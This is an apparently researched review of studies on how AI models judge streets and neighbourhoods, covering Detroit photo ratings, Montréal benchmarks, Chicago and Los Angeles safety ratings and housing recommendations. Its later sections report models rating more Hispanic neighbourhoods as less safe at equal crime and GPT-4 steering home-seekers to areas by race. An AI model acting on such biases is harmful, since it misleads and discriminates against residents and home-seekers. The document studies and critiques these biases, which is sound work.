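GPT-4o's wealth ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with the national sample's, but they were significantly lower than that sample's average for 67% of the photographs. A city could make some use of such ratings to find its poorest-looking streets. But if it gave grants to every street scoring below 4, it would give out far more of them than if it had used people's ratings.

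The researchers ran a t-test on each photograph to decide whether the model's 30 answers differed from the roughly 28 human ones. This test misses small differences. If individual ratings of a street have a standard deviation of 2.3 points, the average of 28 ratings has a margin of error of about 0.9 points either way, so GPT-4o could be off by half a point on every street without the test detecting it. The test would also show a difference on about 5% of photographs by chance alone.

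### "You live in Detroit"

The researchers also told GPT-4o to rate the photographs as though "you live in Detroit". The correlation with residents' ratings went from 0.16 to 0.15 for disorder and stayed at about 0.6 for safety. The instruction did change the level of the ratings. The table shows the share of photographs for which GPT-4o's average differed significantly from the residents'.

| Difference from residents | Standard prompt | "You live in Detroit" |
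|---|---|---|
| Wealth too low | 38% | 55% |
| Daytime safety too low | 11% | 38% |
| Daytime safety too high | 18% | 2% |
| Night-time safety too low | 1% | 4% |
| Night-time safety too high | 52% | 16% |
| Disorder, either direction | 67% | 64% |

The instruction lowered GPT-4o's ratings of wealth and of both daytime and night-time safety. This made the wealth and daytime ratings less accurate, but the night-time ratings became much closer to residents', differing on 20% of photographs instead of 53%. Bollen and colleagues conclude that tailored prompts generally don't improve accuracy. Night-time safety is an exception on this measure, but probably by luck, because the standard night-time ratings were too high and almost any instruction that lowered them would have helped.

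The sentence names an observer, but it may also indicate where the photograph was taken. The lower ratings could therefore reflect Detroit's reputation rather than an attempt to judge the street as a resident would. Either way, the sentence gave the model no information about which streets residents rate worse than others. Similarly, the regional prompts tested by Zhao and colleagues mostly failed to reproduce differences between groups.

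### How much of the local gap is noise?

An average of 28 ratings is partly luck, because a different 28 people would have given a different one. This luck lowers the correlation with anything else, including a model's ratings. How much depends on ρ, the share of the variation in individual ratings that comes from the photograph and not from the person rating it. The reliability of an average of n ratings is

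R = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

and the correlation that researchers observe is roughly the true one multiplied by √R. The table shows what would happen to a true correlation of 0.8 with 28 ratings per photograph.

| Variation due to the photograph | Reliability of the average | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 1% | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 0.15% | 0.04 | 0.16 |

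Noise could account for the local safety correlations of about 0.6 if the photograph explained only 4% or 5% of the variation in residents' answers. That is possible, because how safe people feel on a walk depends heavily on who they are. But the national averages are also based on about 28 ratings, so noise explains the gap between the local and national samples only if Detroiters' answers depended less on the photograph than other Americans' did.

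Noise alone is an unlikely explanation for the disorder result. The photograph would have to explain only about 0.15% of the variation in residents' ratings, as if they had hardly looked at it. But the same residents' wealth ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.73, so they clearly did look at the photographs.

The wording of the question may have contributed. The disorder scale, on which 10 meant very untidy, followed a wealth scale on which high numbers were good, so some respondents may have read it backwards. If a quarter of them did, a tidy street that should average 3 would get 4.25, and an untidy one that should average 8 would get 6.75. The gap between them would halve while the noise stayed the same. The national sample's disorder ratings show no sign of this problem, though paid survey-takers may be less likely to misread a scale.

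Residents may also disagree about what disorder looks like. In the same survey, 39% were satisfied with how vacant lots in their neighbourhood were used and maintained, and 40% were dissatisfied. Some Detroiters might see a mown empty lot as a sign of neglect, while others might see it as part of a well-kept street.

A split-half test could separate these explanations. The residents who rated each photograph would be divided at random into two halves, and the average ratings from one half correlated with those from the other. A strong correlation would mean that Detroiters share a view of disorder that GPT-4o's ratings don't capture, while a weak one would mean that there was little shared view for any model to match.

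### Women, men and race

In Detroit, GPT-4o's ratings were closer to women's than to men's on every question, most of all on safety. In the national sample, its safety ratings matched those of both sexes well. Beneduce and colleagues had found that models' neutral answers were closer to the answers they gave as a man than to those they gave as a woman, so a model's neutral answers can resemble those of its male persona and still match real women's ratings better than real men's.

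Some of the difference in Detroit may arise because women gave more of the ratings. They made up 57% of the weighted sample, or about 16 of every 28 ratings, so their averages should be slightly less noisy than men's. Even if the model matched both groups equally well, this would produce a small gap, though probably not a large one.

Bollen and colleagues conclude that Detroit's racial make-up does not explain the local gap, even though three-quarters of Detroiters are Black. They cite two findings from their supplement. Black Detroiters' ratings were more similar to those of other Detroiters than to those of Black Americans nationally. The models also matched non-Black Americans much better than they matched non-Black Detroiters, although race should affect both comparisons in the same way.

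The unequal group sizes weaken this argument if the researchers measured similarity by correlation. Each photograph had only about seven ratings from non-Black Detroiters, against perhaps 24 from non-Black people in the national sample. If differences between photographs explain 5% of the variation in ratings, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.41 with seven ratings and 0.60 with 24. Black respondents in a nationally representative sample would supply only three or four ratings per photograph, so their averages would not closely match any other group's. Comparing equal numbers of ratings from each group would remove this problem.

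The two surveys also recruited people differently. The national survey used Prolific, whose members sign up to answer questions online, while the Detroit study draws on a random sample of addresses. A model trained on text from the internet might match the Prolific panel better for that reason, wherever its members live. Running the national survey on a random sample of addresses, or the local one on Prolific users in Detroit, would show how much of the gap is due to the city.

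### A benchmark from Montréal

Detroit residents answered four questions about each street. In *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (Mushkani, 2025), a much smaller group of twelve participants from seven community organisations in Montréal described 100 street scenes along 30 dimensions, from seating and vegetation to their overall impression. Half were photographs and half were realistic images made with an image generator. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then filled in the same form.

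On single-answer questions, a model scored a point when it chose the participants' majority answer. On multiple-answer questions, its score was the Jaccard similarity between its answers and those that at least half of the participants chose. The average over all dimensions ranged from 0.16 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.31 for Claude Sonnet. On multiple-answer questions alone, Claude Sonnet scored 0.48. About two-thirds of the dimensions use multiple-answer questions, so that score should give an overall average of at least 0.32 even if the model got every other question wrong. The two figures must come from different ways of averaging, and both are best treated as approximate.

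Five of the seven models did clearly better on visible features than on impressions. Llama 4 Maverick showed little difference, and Qwen2.5-VL did slightly worse on visible features. The easiest dimensions included how open or enclosed the space was, how many people were present, and vegetation, with average scores between 0.39 and 0.47.

This division fits the hardest dimensions less well. Scores were close to zero for sustainability, public amenities and cultural elements, even though the form defines these through things a camera can record, such as solar panels, bins and monuments. Mushkani notes that the images rarely showed evidence of sustainability or public amenities, and attributes the low scores for cultural elements to the interpretation they require.

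The scoring method lowers scores for rare features. For these three dimensions, the form has no "none present" option, only "Not applicable", and the scoring leaves out an image when both the participants and the model choose that. Suppose participants see bins in 5 of 100 images, and a model detects them in four of those and in three others. The model agrees with the participants on 96 images, but the score covers only the eight where either reported a bin. They agree on four of those eight, so the score is 0.5. A low score on a rare feature is therefore weak evidence that models cannot detect it.

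### Agreement among people

Models also scored higher on dimensions where the participants agreed with one another. Mushkani measured this agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If two people give different answers for 20% of images and would differ on 50% by chance, alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

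Some of this relationship is inevitable, because if three people choose between two answers more or less at random, the majority answer is random too, and no model can match it more than half the time. The exceptions are more informative. Participants agreed well about shops, cafés and other economic activity, but the models' scores were only middling, which suggests that the models missed evidence in the images. Participants agreed poorly on the size of a space, yet this was one of the models' best dimensions.

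The benchmark is too small to support many conclusions about any single street. Each image had between one and three completed forms, 230 in all, so the "majority" answer sometimes came from one person.

Its question about overall impression has another weakness. Participants had to choose one of "Inviting", "Accessible", "Comfortable", "Inclusive", "Safe and secure" or "Diverse", or else "Cannot judge" or "Not applicable". A square can be both comfortable and accessible, so two people who feel the same way about it may choose different answers. All six descriptions are also favourable, so someone who found a street threatening could only decline to answer.

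Participants mostly chose "Accessible" or "Comfortable", while several models chose "Not applicable" more often than people did. The models were prompted to use "Not applicable" whenever the evidence was unclear, but participants could choose "Cannot judge" in those cases. The difference may therefore reflect the instructions more than the models' caution.

### Who rates Montréal's streets lower

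In a related project, *Street Review*, Mushkani and Koseki (2025) studied whether different groups in the city rate the same streets differently. They interviewed 28 residents, 12 of whom rated 60 points on 20 streets from 1 to 4 for inclusivity, accessibility, practicality and appearance. Older men, young women and people with mobility impairments gave lower median ratings for inclusivity than young men and LGBTQ+ participants did.

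The interviews give plausible reasons. Statements about accessibility and safety made up 46% of coded statements from people with mobility impairments, 38% of those from older people and 14% of those from young adults. One participant, whose mother uses a wheelchair, said, "Even a small flight of stairs means we have to turn around."

However, the 12 raters fell into six groups, so each group had only about two people. Only two participants had mobility impairments, both older women. The ratings show that these 12 people experienced the streets differently, but not how older men or young women in Montréal rate streets in general. They do give a reason to doubt personas that specify only one trait. Young women gave lower ratings than young men, but among older participants the men stood out for low ratings, so "a woman" alone may not indicate which way a rating should move.

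The researchers also trained an image model on the ratings, with a separate output for each group, and used it to map the whole city from about 45,000 Mapillary images. Its scores are based on what real people said rather than on a general-purpose model's simulation of a wheelchair user. But the map extends the opinions of one or two people to thousands of streets they never saw. The 15,000 training images came from the same 60 points, and images from the same point were given the same ratings.

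The trained model gave more weight to appearance than the participants did. Participants' inclusivity ratings correlated about equally with accessibility (0.55) and appearance (0.54), while the model's predictions for the city correlated less with accessibility (0.51) than with appearance (0.64). An attractive street with steps at every entrance could therefore score higher on the map than it would with the participants who helped to make the map.

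### Keeping disagreement and "cannot judge"

Most benchmarks reduce several people's answers to one correct label. In the ICML position paper *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated*, Mushkani (2026) argues that this discards part of the result. When people disagree about whether a square is comfortable, a model may score low because there is no shared answer, not because it failed. People who decline to answer may lack evidence or may be refusing the question.

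Mushkani therefore wants benchmarks to publish how far people agreed on each question, how often people and models abstained, and how those abstentions were scored. Affected communities should also be able to challenge the categories and the scoring rules. Each revision would get a version number and a record of who took part, so that researchers could still compare models tested on the same version.

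Mushkani defends testing models on comfort and safety, as well as on visible features, because planners will ask models about comfort and safety anyway and would otherwise have no evidence of how the answers relate to people's. This argument is persuasive, since the Detroit gap was largest on a question of this kind. The paper also responds to a proposal to have a model judge the answers instead of people. The scores would be consistent, but only because they would rest on a single interpretation of "comfortable" that nobody could contest.

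Another objection, that negotiation makes benchmarks harder to scale and compare, gets a less complete reply. Version numbers keep results comparable, but they don't determine who should take part in the negotiation or who decides when two groups want different categories. Mushkani acknowledges that representation, authority and resources remain open questions.

According to the paper, publishing agreement and abstention rates would have little value if it changed neither the comparison of models nor anyone's decisions. The Montréal data could provide a first test, because the scoring program can either leave out "Not applicable" or count it as an ordinary answer. The paper gives results under only one of these rules, so it doesn't show whether the choice would change which model scores best.

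### When a planner needs one number

A planner with money to light one street cannot fund a distribution of opinions. In an invented example, 20 residents judge each of two streets:

| Street | Safe | Unsafe | Cannot judge | Safe, among those who judged | Safe, among everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 8 | 67% | 40% |
| B | 10 | 8 | 2 | 56% | 50% |

Street B looks less safe and gets the lights if the planner leaves out the people who could not judge, whereas street A does if the planner counts everyone. Mushkani's argument does not rule out using a single number, such as either of these percentages. But a planner who received only the final score would not know that the decision depended on eight people who declined to answer.

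Disagreement between groups can matter even more. If one resident in ten uses a wheelchair and rates a street's accessibility at 1, while everyone else rates it at 4, the average is 3.7. That average might be adequate for a general report on the city's streets, but a planner deciding where to install ramps needs the wheelchair users' rating. The planner can still use one number for each decision, but calculating the right one requires keeping the underlying ratings.

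The harder problem is the cost of collecting enough ratings from residents. Two or three forms per image, as in Montréal, are too few to show whether people disagree about a particular street. Even with 28 ratings, as in Detroit, the share of raters who call a street safe could easily fall anywhere between about 31% and 69% when half of all residents consider it safe. Asking a model the same question 30 times is much cheaper than asking 30 people but cannot replace it, and the same is true of the repeated runs in da Silva and colleagues' experiment.

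## Neighbourhood names in Chicago and Los Angeles

*Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (Nguyen and Lin, 2026) tested whether a model's rating of a place depends on who lives there. It used only text, whereas the studies described so far showed models photographs, and most varied the viewer. Nguyen and Lin asked seven models how safe it is to walk at night in neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles, then compared the answers with recorded crime and census data. The prompts never mentioned the residents, so any effect of race or ethnicity had to come from what the models associate with the place.

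### Perceived crime and disorder

Sociologists had already found that people perceive more crime in neighbourhoods with more Black residents, even after accounting for measured crime. In *Black Neighbors, Higher Crime?*, Quillian and Pager (2001) matched surveys of how residents of Chicago, Seattle and Baltimore judged crime in their own neighbourhoods with census data and police records. In Chicago and Seattle, they also controlled for how many people in the area said they had been victims of crime, which doesn't depend on police records.

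In Chicago, perceived crime was 0.23 standard deviations higher for each one-standard-deviation increase in the share of young Black men, but only 0.09 higher for the same increase in the logarithm of the police crime rate. The Chicago survey dates from 1978, but the link between perceived crime and the share of young Black men also appeared in Seattle in 1990 and in Baltimore in 1994. In Chicago it was about equally strong among Black and white residents, while in Seattle it was close to zero among Black residents.

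Sampson and Raudenbush (2005), in *Neighborhood stigma and the perception of disorder*, summarised a study in which observers drove through almost 500 small areas of Chicago, filming both sides of the street. Interviewers asked over 3,500 residents of those areas how much of a problem litter, graffiti, public drinking and drug dealing were. On its own, the filmed disorder accounted for 73% of the differences between areas in how much disorder residents perceived. When the researchers also accounted for each area's racial, ethnic and class make-up, perceived disorder was no longer linked to filmed physical disorder, and its link to filmed social disorder halved.

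Black residents reported less disorder than white residents of the same area. But people in every group, including Black residents, reported more disorder as the Black share of the area rose. This suggests a widely shared stereotype more than personal hostility.

Residents might also know about problems that a camera filming by day would miss. To check this, Sampson and Raudenbush used a survey of 725 community leaders who had responsibilities in the areas but lived elsewhere. A neighbourhood's share of Black residents predicted how much disorder the leaders perceived, even after allowing for the filmed disorder and the residents' own reports. A language model has less direct contact with a neighbourhood than these leaders had, since its information comes only from what people have written.

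### Coordinates, names and probabilities

Nguyen and Lin covered 186 places: Chicago's 77 official community areas and 109 residential neighbourhoods in Los Angeles. Each prompt asked how safe it was to walk alone at night in one of these places, from 1 (extremely dangerous) to 10 (extremely safe). It identified the place by its latitude and longitude, by its name, or by both. Coordinates specify the same location without the words people attach to it, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the name. Adding coordinates to the name barely changed the order of the ratings, and the main results use the name alone.

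The researchers did not rely on the single number each model printed. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and they used the probabilities of the ten numbers to calculate an expected rating:

expected rating = Σ k × p(k) / Σ p(k)

Here k runs from 1 to 10 and p(k) is the probability of answering k. Suppose a model gives one neighbourhood a 50% chance of a 3, 40% of a 4 and 10% of a 5. Its expected rating is 1.5 + 1.6 + 0.5 = 3.6. If the model gives another neighbourhood a 60% chance of a 3 and 40% of a 2, the expected rating is 2.6. The model would print "3" for both, but their expected ratings differ by one point.

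Dividing by the total probability of the ten numbers leaves out refusals and other text. That could be misleading if a model was most likely to refuse, but every model gave the numbers at least 99% of the probability on average.

### How much the name adds

The table gives the results for Chicago. Spread is the standard deviation of the ratings across neighbourhoods, on the ten-point scale. The last column is the rank correlation between the name-only ratings and the violent-crime rate, which should be negative if the models rate high-crime areas as less safe.

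| Model | Spread, coordinates only | Spread, name only | Correlation with violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.01 | 0.20 | −0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 | 0.58 | −0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.03 | 0.61 | −0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.06 | 1.15 | −0.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.13 | 0.92 | −0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 1.49 | −0.80 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.12 | 1.67 | −0.78 |

Six of the seven models gave nearly the same rating to every pair of coordinates, so almost all the variation in their ratings came from the name. The names were informative, because the ratings correlated with recorded violent crime in every model. Nguyen and Lin call this calibration, but a rank correlation tests only whether the models put the neighbourhoods in the right order.

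The exception is GPT-4o, whose coordinates-only ratings varied by 0.67 points in Chicago and 0.91 in Los Angeles. Nguyen and Lin conclude that coordinates matter more as models become more capable. However, DeepSeek V4, the newest model in the study, made almost no use of coordinates in Chicago. The trend therefore depends on two models from one company: GPT-4o in both cities, and GPT-4o-mini in Los Angeles only, where its ratings varied by 0.40 points.

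The researchers repeated the test with ten versions of the prompt, which changed the wording, the scale or the stated purpose. Four models gave significant results in the same direction with all ten. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, gave every neighbourhood the same rating with four of the versions. Two versions had the model answer as a particular observer, which made little difference in the paper's worked example. GPT-4o-mini rated Englewood, on Chicago's South Side, 3 with the basic prompt, 3 as a local resident and 4 as an analyst. It also gave a 3 when the prompt was about a child walking there.

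### Why Chicago cannot settle the question

In all seven models, adding the neighbourhood's name lowered ratings in Chicago more where the Black share of the population was higher. A model that responded only to crime would produce the same pattern, because the Black share and the violent-crime rate are correlated at 0.75 across the city's community areas.

Two methods can in principle separate the effect of crime on a neighbourhood's rating from the effect of race. Regression estimates how the rating changes with the Black share of the population when crime and income stay the same. Matching compares neighbourhoods that have nearly equal crime rates but different racial makeups. Nguyen and Lin paired areas where at least 40% of residents were Black with areas where at most 25% were, using an algorithm that minimised the total difference in crime. Only eight pairs were close enough to use,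 because Chicago has few high-crime neighbourhoods with a small Black population.

With eight pairs, no model showed a reliable gap. The average gap was negative in four models and positive in three, although Nguyen and Lin describe the direction as consistent. They also tried looser rules that allowed up to 23 pairs. Most of those gaps were negative, but the paired areas then differed so much in crime that a gap would be expected anyway.

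### Matched pairs in Los Angeles

Ethnicity and crime overlap much less in Los Angeles, where the Hispanic share of a neighbourhood ranges from 4% to 92%. Nguyen and Lin could form 28 pairs there, each matching a neighbourhood that was at least 50% Hispanic with one that was at most 25% Hispanic. Paired neighbourhoods differed by an average of about 9 violent crimes per 1,000 residents, compared with a citywide figure of roughly 60 to 65 over the five years.

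The next table gives the average gap within those pairs. A negative number means the model rated the more Hispanic neighbourhood as less safe. The last two columns give the regression estimates of how many points the rating changes when the group's share rises by one standard deviation while crime and income stay the same.

| Model | Gap in Los Angeles pairs | Hispanic share, Los Angeles | Black share, Chicago |
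|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.18 | −0.06 | +0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.76 | −0.29 | +0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −1.24 | −0.62 | +0.27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.19 | −0.44 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | −1.87 | −0.49 | −0.33 |
| DeepSeek V4 | −2.30 | −0.52 | +0.13 |

All seven models rated the more Hispanic neighbourhoods as less safe, by 0.18 to 2.30 points, and every 95% interval for Los Angeles excludes zero. With coordinates instead of names, the gap disappeared in every model except GPT-4o, where it was 0.34 points.

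Nguyen and Lin illustrate the regression with two neighbourhoods that have the same crime rate and household income, one 11% Hispanic and the other 78%. GPT-4o-mini would rate the second 1.14 points lower, which is about the difference the regression attributes to crime between the city's safest and most dangerous neighbourhoods.

They attribute the 1.14 points purely to who lives there, but a regression cannot establish that. Neighbourhoods with equal crime and income may still differ in density, street lighting or nightlife, and a model may associate a name with any of these. Fame does not explain the result, because GPT-4o-mini's penalty stayed almost unchanged after adding each neighbourhood's Wikipedia page views and how often its name appears in a large collection of training text.

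The Chicago regressions also provide useful evidence, although Nguyen and Lin treat them as uninformative. A correlation of 0.75 between two factors widens the margin of error on each by only about half. In four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4), the 95% interval for the Black share in Chicago lies entirely above the interval for the Hispanic share in Los Angeles. Taken at face value, these results mean the models penalised Black neighbourhoods in Chicago less than Hispanic ones in Los Angeles, if at all.

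The regression may be wrong, because it has so few comparable neighbourhoods that it must assume crime and race affect the rating linearly. Even so, the study is good evidence of a penalty for Hispanic neighbourhoods in one city. It has not shown that the same models penalise Black neighbourhoods more than crime would predict, except perhaps in the case of GPT-4o.

### Moving a name and stating the crime level

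Nguyen and Lin ran two further experiments on GPT-4o-mini. In the first, they attached each name to the wrong city, as in "the Englewood neighborhood of Los Angeles". The order of the ratings hardly changed, and for both sets of names the ratings with the right and wrong city had a correlation of 0.89. Los Angeles names still got lower ratings when the real neighbourhood was more Hispanic, after allowing for its crime rate.

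Real differences between neighbourhoods could still explain the ratings, although the researchers rule this out and conclude that the rating depends on the words of the name, not the place. GPT-4o-mini may recognise Englewood as part of Chicago and ignore the wrong city in the prompt, as a person would. Ratings for names paired with the wrong city still followed crime in the neighbourhood's true city, which fits this explanation. Invented names that sound Spanish or English would be a better test of the words themselves, because they don't belong to any real neighbourhood.

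The second experiment added the neighbourhood's true position in its city's crime ranking to the prompt. If GPT-4o-mini used the name only to guess the crime level, the name should no longer have affected its ratings. In Chicago, the correlation between the Black share and the effect of the name weakened from −0.50 to −0.33. In Los Angeles, the correlation for the Hispanic share strengthened from −0.59 to −0.68, and neighbourhoods with a larger Hispanic share still got significantly lower ratings after allowing for the stated crime level.

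This is the more useful result because it tests an obvious remedy. A developer who adds crime statistics to a prompt cannot assume that the model will rely on them instead of the neighbourhood's name. But the experiment covers one small model from 2024, and a newer one might give the statistics more weight. A ranking also only compares a neighbourhood with the rest of the city (more violent than 70% of it, for example), so the model still has to judge how dangerous the neighbourhood is.

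### Recorded crime as a yardstick

Any claim that a model is too cautious depends on how real danger is measured, and recorded crime is a disputed measure. Police find more offences where they patrol more. If they over-record crime in Hispanic neighbourhoods, those areas are safer than the figures suggest, and the models' penalty is even harder to justify. Under-reporting is a more serious problem for the finding. If residents of Hispanic neighbourhoods report a smaller share of the crimes they suffer, their areas are more dangerous than others with the same recorded crime, and part of the penalty may reflect that difference.

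Nguyen and Lin addressed the effect of policing by sorting offences by how much their counts depend on where officers go. Homicide counts depend on this least, because police learn of nearly every case, while counts of offences that officers mostly discover themselves, such as drug possession and trespassing, depend on it most. If the models' ratings reflected police activity, then among neighbourhoods with the same homicide rate, those with more officer-discovered offences should get lower ratings.

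With the rate of officer-discovered offences held constant, every model's neighbourhood ratings fell as homicide rose in both cities (correlations of −0.18 to −0.74). With homicide held constant, ratings generally did not fall as officer-discovered offences rose. Those correlations ranged from −0.22 to +0.33 in Chicago and were slightly positive in Los Angeles. Los Angeles is the better test because the two rates are only weakly correlated there (0.18), compared with 0.89 in Chicago. However, the Los Angeles police data leave out drug and vice offences, and trespassing dominates the offences that remain.

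The homicide check shows which kind of crime the ratings track, but not whether the ethnic penalty is justified. Repeating the Los Angeles pairs with homicide instead of all violent crime would test that more directly. The result would be less precise, because homicides are so rare that a single neighbourhood's rate is partly chance.

The violent-crime measure also fits the question imperfectly because it includes violence between partners, most of which has little to do with walking alone at night. When a control measures the real risk only roughly, the estimated effect of the demographic variable can include some of the risk that the control misses. If Hispanic neighbourhoods are somewhat more dangerous on average, one with a low recorded rate is more likely to have an undercount than the neighbourhood it is matched with. A penalty could then appear even in a model that responded only to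 danger. Quillian and Pager's study of people has the same weakness, although their second measure of crime reduces it.

Nguyen and Lin's 2024 crime figures for Los Angeles are probably incomplete. The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) began moving to a new records system on 7 March 2024. During the change, according to a notice on the City of Los Angeles' *Crime Data from 2020 to Present*, the dataset would include only incidents entered in the old system. Nguyen and Lin used its successor, LAPD's *Crime Data from 2020 to 2024*, which covers the same old system. If some areas switched earlier than others, crime rates will look too low in the areas that switched first. Researchers can't easily extend the series either, because, according to the LAPD, the old standard counted only the most serious offence against each victim, while the new one counts each type of offence once per incident.

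### Whether hiding the name would help

Nguyen and Lin argue that hiding a neighbourhood's name cannot fix the problem, because it removes the models' accuracy along with their bias. This is true of most of the models they tested. Given only coordinates, these models rate every neighbourhood almost the same, which is fair in a sense but useless to someone choosing a route home.

It is less convincing as a general rule, because an application could leave out the name and supply the crime rate, the street lighting and the time of day instead. The stated-crime experiment tested whether crime figures help when the model also sees the name, so it did not test this approach. A city that has this information may not need a language model to calculate a score, but a chatbot could use it to answer questions.

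GPT-4o's coordinates-only ratings did vary, and it still rated the more Hispanic neighbourhood in a pair 0.34 points lower. Hiding the name may therefore leave some of the bias in place if the model can recognise the location in another way.

Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026), in *The silicon gaze*, go further and argue that such biases are intrinsic to generative AI rather than a fault that developers can correct. They asked GPT-4o-mini to make 20.3 million forced choices between countries, states, cities and neighbourhoods, including which of two New York neighbourhoods has better pizza. An audit of that size can show that biases are widespread in one model, but not that they are impossible to correct, which would require testing attempts to correct them.

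### Does the penalty grow with knowledge?

Models that know more about a city might also have learned more of its stereotypes. Nguyen and Lin measured a model's knowledge by how often it placed a neighbourhood in the right part of the city and how well it told real names from invented ones such as "Ferncroft Heights". They compared both measures with the name shift, the correlation between the effect of the name and the group's share of the population.

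On the first measure, better-informed models had a stronger name shift in Los Angeles (−0.94, p = 0.002), but the relationship in Chicago was weak (−0.47, p = 0.28). On the second measure, the values were −0.75 in Los Angeles and −0.71 in Chicago, and neither was significant at the usual threshold. With only seven models, one or two can determine the result.

The name shift also does not control for crime. In Chicago, a model with perfect information about crime levels and no stereotypes would still have a strong name shift, because crime and race are correlated there. The gaps in the Los Angeles pairs avoid this problem, and they too are mostly larger in the better-informed models. But those models also use more of the scale. DeepSeek V4's gap was about 13 times that of Llama 3.2 3B, while its ratings of Chicago neighbourhoods were about eight times as spread out. Much of the apparent increase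 in stereotyping may therefore come from ratings that vary more in general.

The preprint is also inconsistent about its sample. The results use seven models in both cities, but the list of limitations gives six for Chicago and five for Los Angeles. The same list says that a model's ability to tell real names from invented ones does not linearly predict the bias. These passages may be left over from an earlier draft. The finding of a penalty in Los Angeles does not depend on them, but the claim about knowledge is best treated as a hypothesis.

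### Changing the people in the picture

A photograph can also suggest who lives in a place, through the people on the pavement or the language on the shop signs. *In the eye of the beholder* ran the matching experiment on people, showing respondents the same neighbourhoods with White residents, Black residents or a mixture, assigned at random. Respondents rated housing costs, upkeep, safety, future house values and school quality. White respondents who saw White residents gave higher ratings on four of the five than those who saw Black residents, and ratings for mixed neighbourhoods fell in between.

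No comparable test of a vision-language model's safety ratings seems to exist, but several studies come close. Tang and Law (2026), in *How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception?*, edited 50 street scenes and scored them for safety from 0 to 10. Adding greenery raised the score by 0.65 on average, and repainting pedestrian crossings raised it by 0.77. Removing sign clutter lowered it by 0.63, though only five of those edits passed the quality checks. Tang and Law did not change the people or the language of the signs, and the scores came from an image model trained on Place Pulse, not a vision-language model.

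*GeoBiaset* (Niccoli, Dani and colleagues, 2026) used an image editor to insert a person of one of seven races into 329 scenes from around the world, then asked models where each photograph was taken. With the edits, the share of Qwen3-VL's guesses within 2,500 kilometres of the right place fell from 79% to 65%. Across the four general-purpose models in the main test, 16% to 24% of the edits moved a guess into the region associated with the inserted person's race.

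Some of those moves would happen by chance, since any new figure in the foreground can change a guess. Two checks on GeoCLIP, a specialised location model, suggest that chance does not explain all of them. Covering the same part of the original picture with a black shape caused only about a third of the accuracy loss. Blurring the inserted face recovered 8 to 12 percentage points for the six non-white groups and 2 for the white group. If a bystander's race can change where a model places a street, it could plausibly also change how safe the model rates it, but the study did not test this.

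In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models about people instead of places. They edited only the faces in workplace photographs and asked which of two people the models would feel more comfortable approaching. The models tended to choose women, but preferences by race varied between models.

In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) showed generated pictures of Black and white people in nearly identical everyday scenes to four models from 2023. When asked whether the person lived in the inner city or the suburbs, all four models chose the suburbs more often for white people than for Black people.

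The same models showed no racial difference in their answers when asked directly whether a person in an ambiguous scene was, for example, a burglar or a homeowner. But when Fraser and Kiritchenko asked for descriptions and stories about the pictures, some models linked Black people, especially men, with prison, gangs or guns more often than they did white people. A test of street scenes would therefore need to collect written answers as well as ratings, as da Silva and colleagues did.

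## Neighbourhoods recommended to home-seekers of different backgrounds

A chatbot that associates neighbourhoods with the people who live there may also suggest different neighbourhoods to different people based on those associations. *Racial Steering by Large Language Models* (Liu, So and colleagues, 2024) tested this on GPT-4 with 168,000 written prompts about renting or buying a home. The prompts covered the ten largest US cities where minorities together form the majority, including New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston. They varied the asker's race, sexuality, gender, family status and source of income, such as a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays part of a low-income tenant's rent.

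GPT-4 suggested to minority users neighbourhoods with fewer advantages than those it suggested to white users. *ChatGPT Gives Home Buyers Racially Biased Advice, MIT Study Uncovers* (Keenan, 2024) described an example from an earlier version of the study, which used 1,152 prompts. A Black woman moving to New York got mostly Black, lower-income neighbourhoods, while white users got wealthier, mostly white ones.

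*The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026) summarises the full audit's results by group. GPT-4 consistently directed Black and white users to areas where their own race was the majority, particularly in more segregated cities. It often directed voucher holders to areas with lower opportunity scores. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the audit is now mainly a starting point for testing newer models.

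### Why steering is discrimination

The US Supreme Court has defined racial steering as directing home-seekers who want equivalent properties to different areas according to their race. Trainor (2026), the federal official in charge of enforcing fair-housing law, quotes this definition in a letter to the property industry. The letter also lists examples from federal regulations, such as exaggerating a neighbourhood's drawbacks because of a client's race or telling clients they would not be comfortable with the existing residents.

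An agent can harm clients by leaving out areas, even if every home the agent suggests is real, affordable and pleasant, because clients can't choose an area they never hear about. If two families have the same budget and needs, but an agent shows each only the areas where their own race predominates, both miss homes they could have considered. When many agents do this, the city stays segregated.

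The legal test for steering is whether clients are treated differently, not how good the neighbourhoods are. Trainor cites a federal appeals court's view that a broker who directs all clients to one neighbourhood, whatever their race, is not guilty of racial steering. One client's list of recommendations therefore can't reveal steering. Fair-housing groups look for it by sending agents pairs of testers who differ only in race, and audits of chatbots make a similar comparison by changing one word in a prompt. Trainor also reads the law as requiring intent, which makes it less clear how the law applies to a chatbot.

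### The opportunity index

To compare the recommended places, Liu and colleagues used an index built from seven census measures:

index = z(income) + z(rent) + z(home ownership) − z(poverty) − z(public assistance) − z(unemployment) − z(single mothers)

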